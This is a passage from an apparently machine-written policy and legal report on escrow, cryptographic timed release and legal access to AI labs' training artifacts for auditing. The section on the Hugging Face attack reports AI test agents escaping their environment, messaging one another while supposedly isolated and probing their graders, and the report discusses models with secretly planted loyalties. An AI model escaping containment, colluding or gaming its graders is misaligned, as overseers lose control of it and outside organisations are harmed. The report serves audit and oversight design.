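The escrow agent doesn't judge whether the release condition has occurred. This protects the agent from lawsuits but lets the supplier stop a release simply by objecting.

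Disputes tend to arise over conditions that leave room for judgment. Suppose the contract allows the code to be released if the supplier "fails to maintain" the program. The customer reports a bug and gets replies but no repair for 60 days. When the customer demands the code, the supplier says the bug report is a request for a new feature. A better clause would list the kinds of faults that count and give the supplier 30 days to repair each one.

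US courts often refuse to enforce a clause that takes effect only because a company has filed for bankruptcy, even though bankruptcy looks like a clearer condition for disclosure. A separate rule protects customers who license the software, but it doesn't protect an auditor, who holds no license. The auditor's contract should therefore also include a condition that doesn't mention bankruptcy, such as a failed test opening.

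An AI lab's contract could keep the notice and the period for objections but limit what an objection can stop. The keyholders would open a small sample even if the lab objected. They would wait for a panel's decision before opening more, and the panel would have perhaps ten days to decide.

### Timed release

If the trigger is a date, cryptography can replace the keyholders. A time-lock puzzle hides a key behind a long calculation that extra computers can't speed up. This avoids the weakness of Bellare and Goldwasser's time capsules, which a government could open quickly by using many computers.

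The usual puzzle starts with 2 and squares it again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a public number *n*. Each squaring needs the previous result, so nobody can divide the work. With *n* = 77 and ten squarings, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The lab, which knows that 77 = 7 × 11, has a shortcut:

- (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60
- 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves 4 after division by 60
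- 2⁴ = 16

The lab can use this result to mask the opening key. In a real puzzle, *n* has hundreds of digits, so nobody else can factor it, and solving the puzzle takes trillions of squarings.

The timing is unreliable because it depends on the solver's hardware. In 1999, MIT set a puzzle that it expected to take about 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years, and a team with specialized hardware needed only about two months. Somebody also has to start the calculation and keep it running.

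A randomness network gives a more exact disclosure date. The members of drand, one of the beacons that could pick audit samples, hold shares of a private key *s*. They jointly sign a new round number every few seconds, and each signature can also serve as a decryption key. The method uses a pairing, a function *e* for which *e*(*a*ˣ, *b*ʸ) = *e*(*a*, *b*)ˣʸ. The network's public key is *P* = *g*ˢ.

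1. The lab picks a future round ρ and a random number *u*, and publishes *U* = *g*ᵘ.
2. It masks the opening key with *e*(H(ρ), *P*)ᵘ, where H(ρ) is a hash of the round number.
3. When the round arrives, the network publishes the signature σ = H(ρ)ˢ.
4. Anyone can now compute *e*(σ, *U*) and remove the mask, because both values equal *e*(H(ρ), *g*)ˢᵘ.

The members don't know that the lab's file exists, so nobody can bribe them to withhold its key. But if enough of them collude, they can sign a future round early. If the network shuts down before the date, the file stays closed.

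Neither method lets anyone stop a release after a mistake. Suppose the lab sets a grading rubric to open in 2031 and discovers in 2030 that the file also contains private messages from users. The lab can delete its own copy, but anyone who has copied the encrypted file will still be able to read it in 2031.

Automatic release after silence is even riskier. A lab might agree to send a signed message every month and have a program open the deposit if a message doesn't arrive. If a certificate expired during a holiday, the program could then disclose the whole post-training dataset.

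Timed release suits items that will do little harm when disclosed, such as the reasons for amendments to an old run. For anything more sensitive, the lab can add a second layer of encryption that only the keyholders can remove. The keyholders could then stop a mistaken release, but they could also block a proper one. Release could also depend on the state of technology. For example, a model's artifacts could be opened once openly available models have overtaken it on every risk the lab tracks, though someone would have to judge when that had happened.

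### Legal powers to demand access

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. Recent laws in the EU, Illinois and New York give some outsiders access to labs' records without their consent, but none requires the kind of declaration that would let those outsiders check a training run.

#### European Union

The European Commission has the strongest powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, it depended on the labs' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer.

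Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents the Act obliges a developer to write, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A training dataset could qualify, but the Commission would have to show why it needed the data. Each request must include its legal basis, its purpose, the information sought, the deadline and the possible fines, which covers most of what a good disclosure trigger needs.

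If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules that allow access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and any level of access that the lab's own employees have.

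The rules don't mention training data or reward models. Employee-level access might include them, but a lab could argue that the power covers access to the model, not everything that went into it. Even if the Commission obtained a dataset, it would have no root from the time of training to check the data against, unless the lab had voluntarily logged one.

The Commission can require a lab to turn off logging that would track its access. This would suit an auditor who suspects the lab's leaders, because executives couldn't use those logs to follow the investigation. The Commission has five years from an offense to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. A deposit for use in such cases should therefore last at least ten years.

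According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on the 26th. In one set, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. In another, sent to more than 30 companies, it asked how they complied with copyright rules and asked for summaries of their training data. These summaries are far too general to check a training run.

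Accounts differ on what happens to a company that doesn't answer a request. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies are legally required to reply but risk a fine for not replying only after a second request. Mondaq describes fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring a request.

It's also unclear how far the act applies before a model's release. Some legal experts say it doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees, but says it does apply once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. On either reading, the act may not cover a secretly loyal model that a lab uses only for its own research.

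#### Illinois

Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the final text, requires a lab to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The auditor checks compliance and must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for that purpose, so the auditor's access depends on what the lab has promised. Because the framework has to cover protection of unreleased weights against unauthorized changes, including by insiders, an auditor could reasonably ask for the weights' hashes and access logs, but would have a weaker case for seeing datasets and reward models.

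A lab could strengthen it by stating in its framework that the lab logs a declaration for every training run and keeps a deposit. The auditor would then have to check both, and a materially false statement about either would be illegal unless the lab made it reasonably and in good faith.

The bill lets the lab restrict copying and note-taking and require that the review take place at its own offices. The state receives only a redacted report. The incident reporting rules would not cover most tampering, because an unauthorized change to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

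#### New York

New York's RAISE Act doesn't cover training artifacts. The original bill would have let the attorney general read a lab's unredacted safety protocol. In the final version, a new office in the state's financial regulator receives safety reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the office gets summaries of the risks from models that labs use internally, and that labs may remove trade secrets from their public reports. Enforcement begins in January 2027. The office can adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but giving it access to datasets would probably require a new law.

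### Access after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several outsiders later investigated, and what each could learn depended largely on who controlled the records.

Hugging Face could examine its own systems without anyone's permission. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. But this record could cover only what the agents had done on those systems.

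On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation*, which covers the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Redwood, an AI safety research group, published a report the same day. The EU, Illinois and New York laws gave neither group a right to see OpenAI's records, so their access presumably depended on OpenAI's permission.

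The access was valuable. Hardwareluxx describes the agents as looking for the solution to their test, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to want to understand how the program that scored them worked. A reward model may have encouraged earlier versions to study their graders during training. To check this, an auditor would need the graders, the logged answers and the scores. A disclosure trigger for serious incidents could have given an auditor access to all three within two weeks.

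The Commission first relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic told it. Both companies briefed it before they went public about their incidents, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 6 November, it asked them for more details, including how many incidents happened and how they have changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter that urges the EU to develop its own capacity to verify what labs report.

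Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. An outsider can't tell whether the review covered every run. If Anthropic had logged a commitment to each run as it finished, an auditor could have drawn a random sample from the log and checked whether the review included those runs.

### When a lab would rather refuse

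If the deposit is outside the lab, the keyholders can open it without the lab's help. But the lab can still refuse to unlock a sealed copy on its own premises, to answer questions about the files, or to let the auditor repeat a training step.

A lab that looks only at the money will refuse if

*R* < *S* + *p* × *L*

Here *R* is the cost of refusing, *S* the expected harm from exposing secrets, *p* the chance that the opening reveals tampering and *L* the loss if it does. Suppose a lab has annual revenue of $40 billion, and an opening has a 1% chance of leaking secrets worth $5 billion. *S* is then $50 million.

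An honest lab has nothing else to lose by opening its files, so it compares *R* with $50 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the largest fine for a first violation in Illinois at $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same cap for each violation in New York. Fines of this size wouldn't persuade even an honest lab to open its files, but the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, would.

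Now suppose that the lab's leaders have planted a hidden loyalty in a model, and that opening the declaration has a 50% chance of revealing it, which would lose them $20 billion. Opening then has an expected cost of about $10 billion, so they would rather pay the EU's fine. The Commission can also keep a model off the market in urgent cases if it has preliminary evidence of a violation. If Europe provides a fifth of the lab's revenue, a ban on all its models would cost $8 billion a year, and refusing would cost more than opening after a little over a year.

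#### Adverse presumption

The contract can require everyone to treat any item the lab withholds as if it contained what the accuser claims. US federal courts use a similar presumption for lost electronic files, but only if the judge finds that a party meant to deprive the other side of them. A contract shouldn't require proof of intent, because an outside auditor could rarely provide it.

Presuming that a lab is guilty because it refuses to open its commitment is fair only if honest labs rarely refuse. Suppose 5% of labs have tampered with their models, and 90% of those refuse. If 5% of honest labs also refuse, a lab that refuses has a 49% chance of being guilty. If half of honest labs refuse because the fine is so low, the chance is only 9%. A fine too small to deter a guilty lab can therefore still help, as long as it persuades honest labs to open.

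#### Bonds

The lab can also deposit a bond in advance and lose it if it refuses to disclose. An auditor can collect the bond without years of litigation, but a bond large enough to deter a guilty lab would be billions of dollars, like the one calculated with *OVIG*'s formula. A $100 million bond would be enough for an honest lab with $50 million at stake.

### When someone invents a trigger

People can also abuse triggers to steal a lab's secrets or punish it. A rival could pay someone to file a false whistleblower report, or publish a prompt that tricks a model into praising the lab's chief executive and present the praise as a failed loyalty test. An official could claim to be investigating a safety problem in order to obtain a valuable reward model, or to punish a lab that had criticized the government.

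The simplest defense against rivals is to let anyone report a problem but show the artifacts only to the auditor, so the accuser learns no more than the result. The rules can also require a second evaluator to reproduce a failed test with ordinary prompts that don't ask for praise.

A review panel can reject weak claims before the keyholders open anything. The lab and the auditor could agree on a list of 15 experts and use a public randomness beacon to draw three for each case, so that neither side could choose friendly members. The panel would decide only whether the evidence met the disclosure rule. If the panel missed its deadline, a small opening would go ahead and a larger one would wait.

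Companies and campaign groups that make accusations could post a bond, which they would lose if the panel found that they had acted in bad faith. Employees should be exempt, because few engineers could risk $50,000 to report their employer.

Opening only a small sample at first limits the damage when these defenses fail. If a false report leads to the opening of 300 out of 60,000 conversations, 0.5% of the data is exposed to an auditor who has promised to keep it secret. If a rival arranged a new report every month and the auditor drew a new sample each time, the auditor would see about 6% of the data in a year. The auditor should therefore reuse the same random sample unless a new report gives a reason to draw another.

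Officials are harder to restrain because they may have legal power over the keyholders. The EU's rules offer some protection. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the lab can raise concerns about the expert's independence. The lab's contract can go further by requiring keyholders to release only what the cited law covers and, where the law allows, to give the lab time to challenge the demand in court. Keyholders should also record every opening in the transparency log, with the date, the kind of trigger and the number of items. Keyholders in other countries could then see whether one government was opening far more items than its stated investigations required.

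## How trade-secret law treats deposit and disclosure

Handing over a trade secret usually doesn't end its protection, as long as everyone who can read it has a duty to keep it secret. A lab's lawyers will check this before agreeing to a deposit, because if a keyholder sells the lab's grading rubric to a rival, the lab can sue the rival for taking a trade secret only if the rubric was still protected.

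### The legal tests and four acts

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by lawful means. EU Directive 2016/943 has nearly the same test, requiring that the information be secret, that it be valuable because it is secret, and that its holder have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

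Both laws can protect a collection of well-known parts if outsiders don't know how its owner has combined them. This matters for pretraining data, most of which comes from the public web. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its cleaning methods in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its case against California. It says it protects them by having employees sign confidentiality clauses, giving them access only to the datasets they need for as long as they need them, and staging mock security breaches.

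No published ruling seems to deal with commitments to training data, but the general rules give fairly clear answers for four acts.

Publishing a salted commitment reveals nothing about the artifact, so the secret keeps its value. But other information the lab publishes with it can reveal secrets. For example, the number of leaves in a Merkle tree reveals the size of the dataset, so a lab that considers the size a secret could disclose that number only to the auditor. Leaving out the salts would be a worse mistake. Both laws generally allow people to work out a secret from material they obtained lawfully, so a newspaper that matched its archive against unsalted hashes would probably have done nothing wrong.

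Depositing an encrypted copy also preserves the secret if the custodian and keyholders protect it about as well as the lab does. If the lab restricts access to a rubric but the custodian stores the encrypted copy and its key on the same server, someone accused of stealing the rubric could argue that the precautions weren't reasonable.

An auditor can read an artifact without ending its trade-secret protection if the auditor owes the lab a duty of confidence. The duty should bind each person who sees the artifact and last as long as the secret does. Some US courts have denied protection to information that a company disclosed under a confidentiality agreement that later expired, so a five-year agreement may not protect an artifact deposited for ten years.

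Opening an artifact in public ends its trade-secret protection. If a keyholder published it by mistake, the lab could sue the keyholder but generally couldn't stop a rival who read it in the news from using it. Only the opened items lose protection. Publishing 300 of 60,000 conversations would leave the other 59,700 secret, although a rival could learn something about their style.

### When the government has to pay

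When a law requires a deposit, the government can change the rules after it has the files. The leading case on this is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides, and it objected when the agency wanted to publish some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Whether the EPA had to pay depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

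- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law made no promise of confidentiality. Disclosing this data was not a taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law barred the agency from disclosing it. Disclosing this data would be a taking.
- From 1 October 1978, the law stated in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data. Companies that submitted data anyway had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell their products, so there was no taking.

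Even for the middle period, Monsanto could only claim compensation and couldn't block the disclosure.

A law that requires labs to deposit their artifacts should list from the start the conditions under which a deposit can be opened or published. Suppose a 2027 law promises that only a court can open a deposit, and a 2029 amendment lets a regulator publish all of them. The government might owe compensation for every secret that labs deposited between the two. If the 2027 law had included the regulator's power, the labs would have a much weaker claim to compensation.

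But the Supreme Court later limited the bargain it had accepted for the third period. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government wanted raisin growers to hand over part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. The court said that selling raisins isn't a special benefit that the government can trade for constitutional rights, and it contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A lab would compare its leading AI model to raisins, while California would argue that it is more like a pesticide.

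### What authorities must keep confidential

Anyone can request records from US federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Its Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that information is confidential at least if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary, so a lab should get one in writing. The exemption only permits an agency to withhold records, but a separate law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, the courts or records that only a private trustee holds.

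Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The deletion rule reduces the risk of theft, but it would also prevent an investigator from keeping a dataset for years in the hope of better detectors, which a custodian under contract with the lab could do.

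California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as these concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The public has no way to tell whether a developer has changed the unredacted text since redacting it. A developer could make such changes detectable with almost no effort by publishing a salted commitment to the full text alongside the redacted version.

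### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, has no exception for trade secrets. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the summary must cover at least twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), any data cleaning, and when the data was collected and first used.

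xAI sued in December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. Its motion makes three constitutional claims:

1. The law takes its trade secrets without compensation. By removing its right to exclude others from the information, xAI argues, California is seizing property outright. Even if that is wrong, it says, the law fails the balancing test for regulations, which weighs the economic damage, the nature of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations. xAI began developing models in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill.
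2. The law violates the First Amendment by forcing xAI to speak.
3. The law is too vague. xAI says it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages.

California opposed xAI's request for an injunction against the state's AI data disclosure law, arguing that the law doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets (MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026)). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had never said that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. In response to xAI's vagueness argument, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without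 difficulty.

xAI's First Amendment claim came closest to succeeding. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help consumers choose between models. California therefore has to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026)), but that falls short of the likelihood of success required for an injunction.

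xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges cited their recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, Atkins reported. They hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain large price increases and lets the state publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The industry has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and decide, among other questions, whether under the Takings Clause companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). In June the justices asked the federal government for its views (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug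 Pricing Law*). A broad ruling against Oregon would help xAI even if it loses its own appeal.

According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a victory for xAI on broad First Amendment grounds could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, while a victory on trade-secret or vagueness grounds would probably do them less damage.

#### What the case means for confidential deposit

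A deposit avoids xAI's main complaint about property because the information stays secret. xAI objects that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential, whereas a deposit keeps everything confidential until a trigger occurs. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, thinks disclosure to regulators might plausibly satisfy some of the public interest behind the law. But it wouldn't help consumers choose a model, so California would be unlikely to accept a deposit in place of the summaries.

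The speech claim would be weaker too, because a lab that hands over encrypted files tells the public nothing. But a state might still have to justify the requirement. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, says in its petition that the Ninth Circuit applies the commercial-speech test to all government reporting requirements that compel product-specific information.

Judge Bernal's criticism of xAI's vague claims also shows that a lab that wants protection for a dataset has to identify it in some detail, which is awkward while the dataset is secret. If the lab had recorded a commitment to the dataset in a transparency log, it could show the judge the dataset under seal and prove that it had exactly this data on the date of the log entry.

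### Do companies claim too much?

A company loses nothing by marking something as a trade secret, so companies do it often. Under the Oregon law, drug companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, or more than four per report. The industry association put the total at over 10,500 by the end of 2023. Some of these claims are surely valid, but there are so many that companies don't seem to think hard about each one.

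In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) place xAI in a long tradition of companies resisting disclosure. They write that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades and that drug companies called it overreach when Congress required them to disclose side effects. Rashkovich is a lawyer at an organization that filed a brief against xAI, so this is an advocate's account. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic complied "without apparent difficulty", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, and xAI has not yet explained why its position is different.

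*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, adds that xAI is claiming ownership of material it got from other people. This doesn't address xAI's other argument, that its choice of sources is valuable even if the sources are public. In xAI's example, most developers of a legal model would collect rulings from court websites, but one might find better material on a less obvious site. A rival that learned the name of that site could copy the data the same day.

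The labs' argument gets stronger as the disclosure gets more detailed. A rival gains little from knowing that a lab uses licensed data, but a great deal from knowing its filters, data mix and grading prompts. Foreign states are a particular concern because a court order is unlikely to stop them from using stolen secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking documents about the company's AI supercomputers. His case supports the labs' worry about foreign states, but it also shows that their own employees can steal secrets. Giving access to a few auditors who can't take copies would add little to that risk.

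### Terms that decide matters in practice

#### Liability

Professional firms often limit their liability to the fees they earn. If an auditor charges $2 million and leaks secrets worth $5 billion, such a limit would cover 0.04% of the loss. Even without the limit, no audit firm could pay the full amount, so the lab has to rely mainly on restricting what the auditor can copy. A workable contract might limit liability for honest mistakes to what the auditor's insurance covers and set no limit for deliberate leaks.

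The auditor also needs protection. If its duty of confidence covers its conclusions, the lab can sue to suppress a report of tampering. The contract should therefore let the auditor report its findings to a named regulator and bar the lab from suing over findings made in good faith.

#### Conflicts of interest and staff who leave

An auditor who hopes to work for the lab next year may be reluctant to accuse its chief executive. US law addresses a similar problem in accounting by barring an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year if someone who worked on the company's audit becomes its chief executive or finance chief. The AI contract could extend this to any senior job at the lab. It should also prohibit the auditor's staff from owning shares in the lab or its competitors.

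Staff may also leave for a rival lab, and California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Suing afterwards is difficult. A judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI over former xAI employees because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). It is safer to give each auditor access to only part of one lab's artifacts, and to keep employing people who have seen the most sensitive artifacts on other work until those artifacts are out of date.

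#### Whistleblowers

The DTSA protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity may not cover an engineer who reports poisoned conversations to a private auditor, because the auditor isn't a government official and because secretly training a model to favor its maker's chief executive may not be illegal. The EU directive is broader, since it also covers people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the public interest. In the US, the lab could add protection by promising in writing not to sue anyone who reports suspected tampering to the auditor or the review panel.

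#### Data the lab may not be free to deposit

If post-training data contains conversations with users in Europe, the lab needs a legal basis for giving even an encrypted copy to a custodian, because the keyholders can have it decrypted. Users may also be entitled to have their conversations erased. The custodian can delete one encrypted conversation and keep its leaf hash, so that the remaining items still match the root. But an insider could file false erasure requests to remove poisoned conversations. The auditor should check each request before the custodian deletes anything, and the custodian should keep a public count of deletions.

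Licenses can also restrict deposits, since a publisher that sells its archive to a lab may forbid the lab to pass copies to anyone else. The lab can ask for permission to deposit the data when it negotiates new licenses. Under an older license, it could keep a sealed copy on its own premises if the license allows it to retain the data. Otherwise, the publisher could agree to preserve the exact files it delivered, and the lab could deposit only the salts and the program that cleaned the text. An auditor who obtained the files from the publisher could then run the program and check the result against the root.
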